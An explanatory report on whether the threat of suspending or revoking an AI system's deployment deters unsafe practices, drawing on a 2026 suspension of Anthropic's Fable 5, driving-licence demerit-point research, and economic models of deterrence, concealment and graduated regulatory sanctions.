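# Does the threat of losing permission to deploy deter unsafe AI practices?

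## What suspending an AI deployment means and how it could change behaviour

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, from letting any foreign national use its two newest systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the order on 30 June, after the company trained a new safety filter, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

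Suspending an AI deployment means that an authority temporarily bars a developer from offering a system to users. Governments have long used suspensions on drivers and on companies that need a licence to operate. They hope that the threat of suspension will make developers more careful before anything goes wrong, and that a ban, once ordered, will hold rather than be worked around by the developer and its users. Whether either happens is a question of fact. Governments have ordered few AI systems offline, so much of the evidence has to come from driving and licensed trades, and it is far from obvious how much of it applies to AI.

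### Suspension, revocation and their neighbours

*Deployment permission* is the legal or practical freedom to offer an AI system to users. It sometimes rests on a formal licence, but often only on the fact that no authority has forbidden the system. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, explains in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that a licence bars anyone without one from operating and requires its holder to behave as the licensing authority expects. A developer without a licence has taken on no such duties, and an authority that wants to stop it may have to use a power created for another purpose, as happened with export control in June 2026.

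A *suspension* is a temporary withdrawal of permission, which ends after a set time or when the holder meets certain conditions. A *revocation* has no promised end, and the holder must apply again. The California Vehicle Code (FindLaw, *California Code, Vehicle Code*) makes much the same distinction. Suspension means that the privilege to drive is "temporarily withdrawn", while revocation terminates it and the driver needs a new licence afterwards. The *trigger* is the event or finding that allows or obliges an authority to act, such as a speed reading for a driver. For Fable 5 it was a report that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. A developer in that position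 can only guess which conditions would end the ban.

Fines and civil liability look similar to suspension but work differently. A fine punishes a past offence but lets the activity continue. It also hurts rich offenders less, which *Driving licenses based on points systems* (Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, 2012), a worldwide review, gives as one reason the public tends to think licence points are fairer than fines. Civil liability also costs the offender money, but the money goes to victims, and only after they have suffered harm, sued and won. A suspension can come before anyone is harmed. On the day of the order, Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result.

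A product recall applies to the product itself, even after it has been supplied. Under the EU AI Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "recall" includes disabling a system that deployers already have, while a "withdrawal" stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The two are nearly the same for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, since shutting off access ends both supply and use, and Anthropic described the June order as "recalling a commercial model". They differ for an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because its developer can stop offering the download but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded.

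Suspending a deployment also differs from refusing to approve a release, which happens before anyone depends on the system. A suspension interrupts a system that people are already using (hundreds of millions of them, by Anthropic's account of Fable 5), so it hurts the developer more and is probably harder for an authority to order.

### Three ways a ban can reduce harm

Research on punishment distinguishes three mechanisms. Nagin's *Deterrence* and the National Academies' *The Crime Prevention Effects of Incarceration* define them for prison, and the definitions apply to licences with little change.

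*General deterrence* happens when people who could face a penalty take more care because they fear it, whether or not they have ever been penalised. For example, a commuter with a clean record keeps to the speed limit because she fears losing her licence and needs to drive to work. The AI equivalent would be a developer that has never faced a ban but, after seeing a competitor's model taken offline, spends another month before launch testing its own model for weaknesses by attacking it.

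*Specific deterrence* is the care someone takes because they have experienced the penalty. Gehrsitz (2017), in *Speeding, Punishment, and Recidivism*, found that German speeders who lost their licences for one month were about 20% less likely to reoffend within a year, and he attributes most of the drop to the experience of the ban. In AI, the equivalent would be a developer testing its next model more thoroughly after the authorities suspended its last one. The filter that Anthropic trained in June 2026 blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it is a weaker example than it looks. The company built it while the order was in force and while working with the government to get the order lifted, so the filter doesn't yet show a change of habit. Punishment also doesn't reliably teach caution. Nagin reads the research as showing that prison, compared with penalties outside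 prison, either leaves later offending unchanged or makes it slightly worse.

*Incapacitation* prevents harm by putting the driver, firm or system out of action, whatever anyone's motives. *Throw Away the Key or Throw Away the Jail* (de Figueiredo, 2016) studied drunk drivers in Arkansas using some 200,000 alcohol tests and concluded that penalties worked mainly through incapacitation. After one law lengthened suspensions, reoffending fell while the suspension lasted, but the gain ended soon afterwards. In the AI case, neither attackers nor defenders could use Fable 5 to look for software flaws in the second half of June.

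A regulator needs to know how a ban reduces unsafe practices. If it works mainly by incapacitation, stopping the banned developer from deploying, a short ban achieves little and evasion can undo its whole effect. If it works mainly by general deterrence, discouraging other developers, the best ban is one that the authority hardly ever has to impose.

A fall in total accidents does not show that suspending licences changed how people drive. Suppose 1,000 drivers who would together crash 100 times a year lose their licences for six months and all stay off the road. They will have about 50 crashes that year even if they all drive exactly as before when they return. Someone who sees only the annual figure may wrongly conclude that the suspension made them safer drivers. The National Academies identify the same problem in studies that compare imprisonment rates with crime rates, which estimate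 a total effect but cannot separate deterrence from the effect of keeping offenders locked up.

If crashes stay lower after a driving ban ends, the cause must be something other than the driver's absence from the road. During the ban, the causes are harder to separate. *Prevention of Drinking and Driving*, a review of drink-driving measures, reports that more than half of suspended drivers keep driving, though they seem to drive less often and more cautiously. Fewer crashes during a ban may therefore reflect less driving, better driving or both. Drivers also tend to lose their licences after an unusually bad run, and some would have improved without a ban.

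The error can also go the other way, because people who receive bans are on average worse drivers than people who do not. When Gehrsitz ran a simple comparison on his German data, suspension appeared to *increase* reoffending, even after he allowed for age, sex and state. To avoid this problem, he compared drivers just on either side of a 365-day cutoff in the law, who should be alike except for the ban. The ban lasts one month, a twelfth of a year, so if offences are spread evenly, being off the road could by itself explain a drop of only roughly 8%, well short of 20%.

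The Arkansas results also depended on which outcome de Figueiredo measured. Crashes stayed lower after the suspension ended, but reoffending did not. Legislators had combined the longer suspensions with mandatory victim panels and a push for breath-testing ignition locks, so neither result can be attributed to the suspensions alone.

### How a points system works

Most drivers who lose a licence for ordinary offences lose it by accumulating *demerit points*, which an authority records for each offence. The points expire after a time, and the driver loses the licence when they reach a threshold. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño counted 44 countries with some such system. There are two variants, which are arithmetically equivalent. In the more common one, which the United States pioneered, a driver starts at zero and adds points; most Australian states suspend a full licence at 12 points within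 three years. In the other, which France, Italy and Spain use, a driver starts with a stock of points, loses some for each offence, and loses the licence when none are left.

Germany's traffic rules before a 2014 reform, as Gehrsitz describes them, combined fines, points and licence suspensions. Driving 10 km/h over the limit brought only a small fine. Faster speeding added points, and the worst offences also brought an immediate suspension, which was one month for driving 45 km/h over the limit. A driver who reached 18 points lost the licence permanently. Two years without an offence cleared the record, but any new offence within that time restarted the two-year wait for all the driver's points.

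Many countries make the scheme more lenient or stricter. Authorities in France, Spain, Ontario and Michigan send warning letters to drivers approaching the limit. Some systems let drivers win points back by avoiding offences for a period or by taking a road-safety course at their own expense. New drivers often face a lower limit, and New South Wales doubles the points for some offences over holidays. In some places, insurers consider a driver's record when deciding whether to renew a policy.

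The threat of losing a driving licence under a points system grows with each offence. If every offence carries three points and the threshold is 12, the first brings little beyond the fine, but a driver who commits a fourth loses the licence. Somebody with nine points therefore has far more reason to slow down than somebody with none, though that reason weakens as the points expire. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño list deterrence as one aim of these systems, alongside correction, education and selection, which means getting repeat offenders off the road and is a form of incapacitation. Education makes deterrence harder to identify, because a driver who improves after a course may have learned something without being deterred.

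Anthropic received no such series of warnings before the order on Fable 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after the launch, and took effect immediately.

### Where a developer is unlike a driver

A driving ban legally takes a person off the road, but suspending one AI system can leave a company's other systems on sale, as every other Claude model was in June 2026. Penalty points are recorded against the driver rather than the car, but it is unclear what they would be recorded against in AI. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are two products with different safeguards on the same underlying model. A regulator could record an incident against the product, the model or the firm, and each choice would leave the company different ways to avoid the penalty.

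A model is also a file, which its developer can copy, adjust and rename. *Evasion* means carrying on the forbidden activity during a suspension, whether openly, secretly or under another name. A suspended driver can do that only by driving, but a developer can release a *successor system*, a model or product that continues the suspended one under a new name, version or owner. If the weights are open, other people can also keep running the original without the developer's help. Wheeler compares unlicensed use of open models to pirate radio, which the FCC looks for with direction-finding vehicles; it traced one station to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. A model on a private machine is harder to find because it sends out no such signal, whereas a pirate station has to broadcast to be of any use.

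Many users reach Anthropic's models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a ban has to take effect there too. Users can also switch to a rival's model. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that, according to the Amazon report, Fable 5 had found. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but if it is right, taking Fable 5 offline prevented little of the harm that prompted the order. Drink-driving bans don't have this problem, because banning one driver doesn't lead another to drive drunk instead.

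Firms can afford to contest an order for longer than most drivers can afford to contest a ticket. Unlike drivers, they can also bargain and help write the standards used to judge them. Anthropic obeyed the June order while publicly disputing it, and by the end of the month it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging how severe a jailbreak is.

The most serious difference may be that AI incidents grave enough to bring a ban are rare, whereas speeding is common. Germany's traffic registry held more than 10.5 million entries on about 6.3 million offenders when Gehrsitz used it. A careless AI developer may go years without a grave incident. Even a careful one may still have one, since Anthropic suspects that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Nagin concludes from the research on crime that the likelihood of getting caught deters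 more than the severity of the punishment. If that also holds for companies, a ban that is almost never imposed is a poor deterrent, even if it is drastic.

Developers ought to be easier to deter than drivers in one respect. The National Academies note that many offenders do not know the penalties, act in a rage, or are drunk or high at the time. A company with lawyers and a planned launch can weigh the risk of a penalty calmly. But it needs to know what would trigger the penalty, and Anthropic says governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should make them act.

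### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models can show under what conditions a revocable licence should make its holder take care, but not whether those conditions hold or how large the effect is.

Crash counts from before and after a points law are the natural place to look for general deterrence, because they include drivers who never collect a point. But points laws are rarely introduced alone. They often come with more policing and publicity campaigns, and Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño report that researchers find it very difficult to separate the effects. Studies that compare individual drivers across a legal cutoff are much better at isolating how a ban affects the person who serves it. They provide almost no evidence about general deterrence, because drivers on both sides of the cutoff live under the same law and face the threat of the same ban.

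Research on people who drive while suspended helps show whether people obey bans, but it relies on drivers admitting the offence or police catching them, so it probably misses the most careful evaders. Companies with operating licences resemble AI developers more than motorists do, because they have lawyers, several lines of business and the option of starting again under another name. But authorities seldom withdraw such licences, and when they do, the firm is often already in trouble, so it is hard to tell what the withdrawal itself changed.

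The only direct evidence comes from cases in which governments have taken AI systems offline. These cases can show whether a system actually became unavailable, how quickly, and what its developer changed to restore it. Each is a single event with nothing to compare it to, and much of the record comes from the company or government involved. The cases are weakest as evidence of general deterrence, because if a developer delayed a launch in response to Fable 5 going offline, the public would not know unless the developer announced the delay and the reason.

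## Economic models of a licence that can be lost

Economists usually analyse rule-breaking as a choice like any other. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. The *expected penalty*, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, holds them back. For somebody who doesn't mind risk, a 10% chance of losing $1,000 is as bad as a 1% chance of losing $10,000, since both cost $100 on average.

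Taken literally, Becker's argument favours rare and drastic punishments, because catching offenders is expensive while raising a fine costs the state almost nothing. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, repeat his point that an authority whose fine is below the maximum could raise it, inspect fewer people and get the same deterrence for less money. An AI regulator who followed this advice would threaten a very long ban and rarely check for violations.

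Research on crime suggests that this would work badly. Nagin considers the likelihood of getting caught more important than the severity of the punishment, and finds that severity has diminishing returns. Adding years to an already long sentence deters few people, perhaps none, but a short punishment can deter a good deal if it is nearly certain. In a randomised trial he describes, the imminent threat of even a brief jail term made people pay overdue court fines. He suggests that certainty may matter so much because an arrest damages people's reputation whatever the sentence. A developer might similarly lose business customers as soon as a regulator opened an investigation.

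The effect of swift punishment is less clear. Nagin points out that it is always better to pay a fine later, but a person facing prison may sensibly want to get it over with. An AI developer has a stronger reason to prefer delay, because models go out of date. A ban on a model does the developer very little harm if a replacement has already launched.

### Why take the licence and not just money

The ideal fine equals the harm done divided by the chance of catching the offender, so it exceeds the harm unless the authority catches every offender. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) derive this result in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, but point out that nobody can pay more than they own. If an AI system causes $1 billion of harm and the authorities can prove who was responsible one time in four, the fine should be $4 billion. A start-up with $300 million in assets will treat that as a fine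 of $300 million and take too little care.

Governments cap traffic fines partly because fines weigh unequally on rich and poor. *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues, 2011) gives another reason, which is that very high fines lead more drivers to escape paying. Taking away a licence partly avoids these problems, because it removes future earnings, which a poor offender may have even without savings, and it stops the activity. But a company that is about to fail anyway has few future profits to lose, so it may risk its licence as readily as its remaining cash.

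Suspension also deprives users of a service they valued, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another, which Polinsky and Shavell count as no loss to society. They show that when a punishment does cause a loss to society, it is better to punish only those who failed to take care than everyone who causes harm. If the penalty is large enough and the authority judges care correctly, everybody takes care and the authority never has to impose the penalty.

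### When care pays

Suppose a developer can spend *c* a month on a precaution, such as a larger team that attacks its own models to find weaknesses. Without the precaution, the chance of a grave incident in a given month is *p0*; with it, the chance is *p1*. An incident leads to a suspension with probability *q*, and a suspension costs the developer *L* in lost profit. A careless developer expects to lose *p0 × q × L* a month. A careful one expects to lose *p1 × q × L* and also pays *c*. Taking care is therefore cheaper if

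*c* < (*p0* − *p1*) × *q* × *L*.

In an invented example, the precaution costs $2 million a month and cuts the monthly chance of an incident from 5% to 2%, and half of all incidents lead to a suspension. The precaution then reduces the expected monthly loss from suspensions by 0.03 × 0.5 × *L*, where *L* is the loss from one suspension. For this to exceed the precaution's cost, *L* has to be more than about $133 million. If the system earns $100 million of profit a month, the developer must expect a suspension to last at least about six weeks.

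That assumes the developer loses all of the profit while the system is down. If 70% of the customers move to its other models and are just as profitable there, it loses only $30 million a month, and the ban has to last about four and a half months. If customers leave permanently for a rival, a shorter ban would be enough, because the developer keeps losing money after the ban ends. So a six-week ban could be a mild punishment for a company with a dozen models and ruinous for one with a single product and strong competitors.

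The condition depends on the difference between *p0* and *p1*. If nobody knows how to make AI incidents much less likely, that difference is small and even a very large *L* won't lead developers to take much more care. If the precaution had cut the monthly risk only from 5% to 4.5%, *L* would have to exceed $800 million. The developer might respond by releasing fewer models, which may or may not be what the regulator wants.

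A regulator can deter carelessness with a shorter ban if it considers how the incident came about. Suppose that after an incident it never suspends a developer who took the precaution, but still suspends half of those who didn't. Taking the precaution now removes the entire 2.5% risk of suspension (5% × 0.5), so the loss needed falls from $133 million to $80 million, or about 24 days of profit. This example illustrates Polinsky and Shavell's argument for punishing only the careless. However, the regulator must know what good practice was and whether the developer followed it. The more often it mistakenly suspends careful developers, the less developers gain from taking care.

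Deterrence depends on what developers believe *q* to be. Polinsky and Shavell note that people can be slow to notice a change in enforcement, so extra inspections may deter nobody for a year. Because AI suspensions are so rare, a single well-publicised suspension order could change developers' estimates a lot, though it is hard to say by how much or for how long.

The formula also treats a company as one person. An engineer or product manager who gains from an early launch doesn't personally lose $133 million if it goes wrong. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a company threatened with the right penalty will want to control its staff, but that the ways it can punish them, such as cutting their pay or firing them, may be too weak. That is a reason to hold individuals liable as well, which suspending a product does not do.

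### Why the last points cost the most

Under a demerit point system, the threat of losing the licence can grow steeply with each offence. Suppose that each offence brings one point, that a driver loses the licence at three points, and that the licence is worth 300 units to the driver. At every stage, there is a 20% chance of another offence before the existing points expire. A driver with two points then has a 20% chance of losing 300, an expected loss of 60. A driver with one point has a 20% chance of reaching that position, an expected loss of 12, and a driver with no points has an expected loss of 2.4.

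| Points held | Expected loss | Cost of one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 12 | 48 |
| 2 | 60 | 240 |
| 3 | 300 | (licence lost) |

Each offence adds five times as much to a driver's expected loss as the one before it, although the law attaches one point to each. This calculation assumes that drivers don't change their behaviour as they gain points. If those with two points drive more carefully and halve their risk to 10%, their expected loss falls to 30, and a first point then adds only 4.8, because drivers know they can be careful later.

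Bourgeon and Picard (2007), in *Point-record driving licence and road safety*, built the economic model of point-record licences that later work extends. In their model, normal drivers respond to incentives, and the threat of losing the licence deters most of them. Reckless drivers don't respond, so the system aims to get them off the road. An authority can't directly observe which kind a driver is, but the records of the two kinds differ over time. This helps explain why it can make sense to let drivers win points back. A normal driver who has had bad luck can avoid offences for two years and start again, while a reckless driver probably can't. Bourgeon and Picard also consider taking the licence away immediately for very serious offences.

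Fines are still useful in this model. As Pinquet and colleagues report, Bourgeon and Picard find that the fine should be as high as the law allows and should not vary with the driver's record. In the ladder above, adding a fine of 20 for every offence roughly triples the cost of the first, from 9.6 to 29.6, but raises the cost of the last only from 240 to 260. The fine deters drivers with clean records, who are far from losing their licence, while the points deter those close to the limit.

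In Bourgeon and Picard's model, a driver either takes care or doesn't, whereas Pinquet and colleagues let care vary continuously. Their driver chooses an effort *e* to minimise *e* + λ(*e*) × Δ*u*, where λ(*e*) is the rate of offences, which falls as effort rises, and Δ*u* is how much worse off one more offence would leave the driver over a lifetime. If points never expire, effort rises with every point. Where each offence is removed from the record after two years, as in Quebec, effort jumps after an offence and then declines as its removal gets closer. If Δ*u* is too small, even a little effort isn't worth making, so the driver makes none. The first penalties in a graduated scheme may therefore have no effect unless they include a fine.

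Penalties that rise in steps can also weaken deterrence if the steps are badly spaced. From 1992, Quebec charged drivers an insurance premium that rose in steps with their demerit points. Pinquet and colleagues calculated that, just before renewal, one more offence would cost a driver with two points an expected $47.65, but a driver with four points only $3.43, because a typical offence wouldn't take the second driver to the next step.

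Outside traffic law, the best-known system of escalating penalties is California's "three strikes" rule, under which a third serious felony brings at least 25 years in prison. One of the studies that Nagin finds convincing compared people with two strikes to similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among those with two strikes. The threat of a third strike therefore did deter crime, but the effect was modest for so severe a penalty, and the study estimated that the extra imprisonment cost much more than the crimes it prevented would have. Studies of individual records suggest that drivers close to losing their licences also become more careful.

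A points system is harder to apply to AI because it needs offences to be fairly common. If the chance of a further incident before the points expire is 2% rather than 20%, the expected loss is about 0.12 from a first point and 5.9 from a second, compared with 294 from the third. Nearly all of the deterrence comes from the third point, and hardly any developer ever gets that far. A points system for developers would have to count smaller and more frequent failings, such as late incident reports, skipped tests or unfixed jailbreaks. That would help only if those failings predict grave incidents, as traffic offences predict crashes.

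### Watching past offenders more closely

A regulator can also change how often it inspects. The economist Winston Harrington proposed a model of this in 1988 to explain why many firms obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines small. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups. It rarely inspects firms in the trusted group and punishes their violations lightly. If it catches one of them breaking the rules, it moves that firm into a strict group with frequent inspections and heavier fines. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection gets a chance to return to the trusted group.

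Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, assign numbers to the model. The regulator inspects trusted firms 20% of the time, with a fine of 50, and strictly supervised firms 50% of the time, with a fine of 300. Obeying the rules costs 200 a period. The expected fine is only 150 even in the strict group, so a firm that thought one period ahead would break the rules in either group. But suppose that passing an inspection gives a firm in the strict group a 90% chance of release, and that the firm values each future period at 90% of the one before it. The firm then expects to pay about 877 in total if it obeys until released and 1,500 if it never obeys, so the prospect of release gives it a reason to obey that the fine alone does not.

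The threat works only if a firm under close supervision has a good enough chance of release. If the chance of release after a clean inspection is 10%, obeying costs the same firm about 1,737, and it is better off not obeying. A developer put under close supervision with no clear way out may therefore take less care.

In Harrington's model, oddly, firms under strict supervision obey, while trusted firms cheat until they are caught. Cason and Gangadharan tested the game on 114 students, who roughly followed this pattern, but less sharply. In the case just described, the best strategy was never to comply in the trusted group and always to comply in the strict one. The students complied 11% of the time in the first and 63% in the second. Data from real firms fit the model loosely. American pulp and paper mills faced extra inspections for one or two quarters after a violation, and inspections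 of Canadian petroleum storage sites slightly reduced later violations.

Cason and Gangadharan describe a model with a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms can never leave. Being placed in it is close to having a licence revoked. Violations fall dramatically if inspectors never make mistakes, but if they sometimes fail a firm that obeyed, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. This is a serious objection to permanently banning AI developers after a fixed number of grave incidents, since even a careful developer may have one.

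Harrington also assumed that firms are alike and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that the result may not hold without those assumptions. An AI regulator is unlikely to know what a particular safety measure costs a given developer. A rival explanation of the original puzzle, in *Regulatory dealing*, is that the US Environmental Protection Agency lets some violations pass to get better compliance elsewhere. If regulators bargain like this with a developer that has many products, leniency over one product does not necessarily mean that the threat is empty.

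### The incentive to hide incidents

In the model so far, the regulator determines *q*, the chance that an incident leads to a suspension. But the developer is often the first to know about an incident, and sometimes the only one, so it can lower *q* by not reporting the incident.

Suppose that reporting an incident brings a suspension that costs *L*. If the developer hides it, the regulator finds out anyway with probability *d*, and then imposes the same suspension plus an extra penalty *F* for hiding. Silence has an expected cost of *d* × (*L* + *F*). The developer reports only if this is more than *L*, which means

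*F* > *L* × (1 − *d*) / *d*.

With the $133 million loss from the earlier example and a 20% chance of discovery, the extra penalty *F* has to exceed $532 million to deter hiding. Without this penalty, hiding pays whenever discovery is less than certain. A longer ban doesn't change this, and it raises the required *F* in proportion.

Concealment also weakens the incentive to take care. If developers hide every incident and the regulator discovers one in five, *q* drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and the loss needed to make the $2 million precaution worthwhile rises from $133 million to $333 million. A regulator who responds to poor compliance by threatening longer bans may mostly encourage concealment. California's regulators accused Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, of withholding information about a crash in 2023.

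Kaplow and Shavell's remedy is to penalise offenders less if they report themselves. People report what they did only if the penalty for reporting is no higher than the expected penalty for silence, so the authority should set the two equal. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the fine is $1,000 and the authority catches one offender in ten. Reducing the fine to $99 for those who own up is just enough to make them do so, and deterrence barely changes because offenders expected to pay $100 anyway. The authority spends less on detection and learns about problems earlier, so that somebody can contain a toxic leak, or other developers can check their own models after a jailbreak.

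In the running example, if every reported incident leads to a suspension, a loss of about $67 million, or 20 days of profit, is enough to make the precaution worthwhile, because 0.03 × $67 million is about $2 million. If only a fifth of hidden incidents come to light, the total penalty for hiding one has to be five times as large, about $333 million or 100 days of profit, to make hiding as unattractive as reporting. Under the harsher scheme, where even developers who report face a $133 million suspension, a developer caught hiding an incident has to lose $665 million in all.

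A company can report only what it knows, and it can choose not to look. Polinsky and Shavell cite Arlen's 1994 argument that companies may have a reason not to monitor their employees if finding a violation makes the company liable. An AI developer could avoid awkward reports by keeping fewer logs or testing less after launch. Lighter treatment for companies that report doesn't fix this, so a regulator would probably also have to require a minimum of monitoring.

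Aviation is the usual model for milder treatment of people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names before passing the reports on. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a fine or licence suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have no recent violation on record. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

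The design is clever because reports go to a body that cannot punish anyone. But the waiver excludes accidents and crimes, so it covers only the events that come before a disaster. A similar AI scheme would collect near misses, such as a jailbreak found before anyone used it, but would do little to make a developer admit to an incident serious enough for a ban. Anonymity would also be much weaker, because only a few companies have frontier models, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots, and a technical description of the failure would often identify the company.

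### Whether the regulator will dare

All of these calculations assume that the regulator carries out its threat. But after an incident, a ban can no longer deter it and will hurt everyone who relies on the system. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) warn in *Deployment corrections* that customers may come to depend on a newly deployed model, which makes it hard for even its developer to switch it off. A regulator would face the same problem, under pressure from hospitals and emergency services that use the model.

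Suppose a suspension would prevent $50 million of further harm but cost users $200 million. A regulator that considers only this case will leave the system running, and developers can anticipate that. If they put the chance of a suspension after an incident at 5%, the precaution is worthwhile only if a suspension would lose them at least $1.3 billion. That is more than a year of profit, and a regulator unwilling to suspend a system for six weeks will certainly not do so for a year. A developer can also protect itself by becoming indispensable. The regulator's best reason to act anyway is that giving way once makes its later threats less believable.

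The order on Fable 5 shows that a government will sometimes suspend a widely used system, though in that case users could turn to other models. Competition makes the threat of suspension more believable, because users lose little when they can switch. It also makes a suspension hurt the developer more, as long as users switch to another company's model.

The best-known reply to the credibility problem is Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which argues that regulators need a graduated set of sanctions, usually drawn as a pyramid. A regulator begins with persuasion and moves up through warnings, fines and criminal penalties only if the firm fails to cooperate. Suspension and revocation of the licence are at the top. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator whose only penalty is drastic will rarely dare to use it, and that firms will know this. If the regulator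 also has milder penalties, they reason, it can always respond to a violation in some way, and most firms will cooperate near the bottom of the pyramid because they know that continued refusal can lead to losing the licence.

There is some evidence that mild penalties work better when a severe one backs them. In the fine-payment trial that Nagin describes, people had been ignoring the court's mild penalty, but it became effective once the court visibly backed it with the threat of jail. Graded penalties also give an offender a reason to stop. If a minor incident already brings the maximum ban, a developer faces no further penalty for letting it become a major one.

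But a ladder of sanctions doesn't make the threat of revocation credible, and the milder sanctions deter largely because of that threat. If the authority takes the licence in only one case out of ten, the three-point driver's expected loss is 30 instead of 300, and every other figure in the table also shrinks to a tenth, including the expected loss from the first point. A firm that knows the regulator will never revoke its licence has little reason to fear a warning letter, apart from any damage to its reputation.

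The ladder helps most if a regulator would be willing to use its middle rungs and they still cost the developer real money. O'Brien and colleagues list several measures short of shutdown: blocking particular users, limiting how much each customer can use the model, removing capabilities, and forbidding high-stakes uses. Their framework is for developers acting voluntarily, but a regulator could order the same measures. In one of their scenarios, a company restricts a misused model to customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy firms. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are of little use for an open-weight model.

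Suppose a regulator bars a developer from signing up new customers, which costs the developer $20 million a month but inconveniences hardly any existing users. Because this order is much easier to give than a shutdown, developers expect it after nine incidents in ten. The loss needed to make a developer take care is then about $74 million, so a freeze of under four months would deter as well as the six-week shutdown that the regulator might never have imposed. That is the strongest case for the ladder, and it fits Nagin's evidence that a moderate penalty works if people can count on it. However, a freeze doesn't reduce harm from existing users, so the regulator gives up most of the incapacitation.

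Escalating penalties step by step also takes time. Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind inspectors who visit the same factory or nursing home repeatedly and learn how the firm responds. But an AI developer's first grave incident may be the one that matters. Bourgeon and Picard allow for such cases with immediate withdrawal of the licence for very serious offences, which means the regulator has to start with the penalty it is most reluctant to use.

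## Crash rates before and after points systems were introduced

If the threat of losing a licence makes drivers more careful, crashes should fall across a country when it starts a points system. Researchers have studied Spain, which started its system on 1 July 2006, more than any other country. Road deaths there fell by about 60%, from 4,442 in one year before the system started to 1,785 in 2025. The head of the national traffic agency estimates that points have saved around 10,000 lives, according to Murcia Today's *Spain's points-based driving licence turns 20* (2026).

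A simple before-and-after comparison proves little, because roads were getting safer anyway. In *Estimating the Impact of the Penalty Point System on Road Fatalities*, Martínez-Gabaldón, Méndez Martínez and Martínez-Pérez (2019) looked at six EU countries that had no points system between 1995 and 2010 and found that road death rates fell in all six.

Researchers therefore try to estimate how many people would have died without the new system. In the most common design, an *interrupted time series*, they fit a trend to the years before the law, adjust for the season, the economy and the amount of driving, and extend the trend past the start date. Suppose deaths were already falling by 5% a year and stood at 1,000 in the last year before the law. The trend predicts 950 for the next year. If 855 people die, the researchers credit the system with a 10% reduction, although deaths fell by 14.5%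 from the year before.

A trend can't account for other changes that happen at about the same time, such as the extra policing that often comes with a points law. Spain also ran a six-month advertising campaign and posted a letter to all of its roughly 14 million drivers. It made serious speeding and some drink-driving crimes in December 2007, and soon afterwards entered a deep recession, in which people drive less. Any of these could have reduced deaths. Publicity is a special case because a penalty can deter only people who know about it. A government evaluating the whole package can reasonably count the campaign as part of it, but shouldn't then expect the same result from a law introduced without publicity.

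Some errors make a points system look less effective than it is. If drivers become more careful as soon as the government announces the law, the "before" period already contains part of the effect. One Italian study reports such an effect two years before the system started.

### The 2012 meta-analysis

Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño found almost 50 studies of points systems and kept 26, from 11 countries. They excluded simple before-and-after counts and some government reports they considered suspicious. They averaged the results in two ways. A *fixed-effects* average assumes that points systems have the same true effect everywhere and that studies differ only by chance, so the most precise studies dominate. A *random-effects* average allows the true effect to vary from place to place, which gives less precise studies more weight.

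| Outcome | Number of estimates | Fixed effects | Random effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in crashes, deaths and injuries | 24 | 19.3% | 15.8% |
| Fall in offences and risky driving | 18 | 31.8% | 27.4% |
| Fall in hospital cases from crashes | 8 | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| How long the effect lasted | 20 | 16.6 months | 15.9 months |

The studies' results varied by far more than chance would explain, so the random-effects figures are more reliable. For crashes, deaths and injuries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 20%. The hospital figure is hard to believe as a national effect, because four of the five hospital studies come from Ireland and mostly count injuries to the spine, face or eyes, which are rare. The entire result of one of them was a drop from 33 admissions to 17.

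Even 15.8% may be too high. Plots of the data were lopsided, as they would be if researchers had left disappointing results unpublished, though two statistical tests found no sign of this bias. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño also seem to have averaged the logarithms of the percentage reductions, which would have excluded any study in which crashes stayed level or rose, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm.

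They also claim that the effect wears off in under eighteen months. In 11 of the 20 results on duration, it lasted a year or less, typically with a sharp fall in the first months that soon shrank. In the Czech Republic, deaths were about 30% lower for three months, and then the effect disappeared. In Ireland, admissions to the national spinal injuries centre dropped in the first six months but not in the next six.

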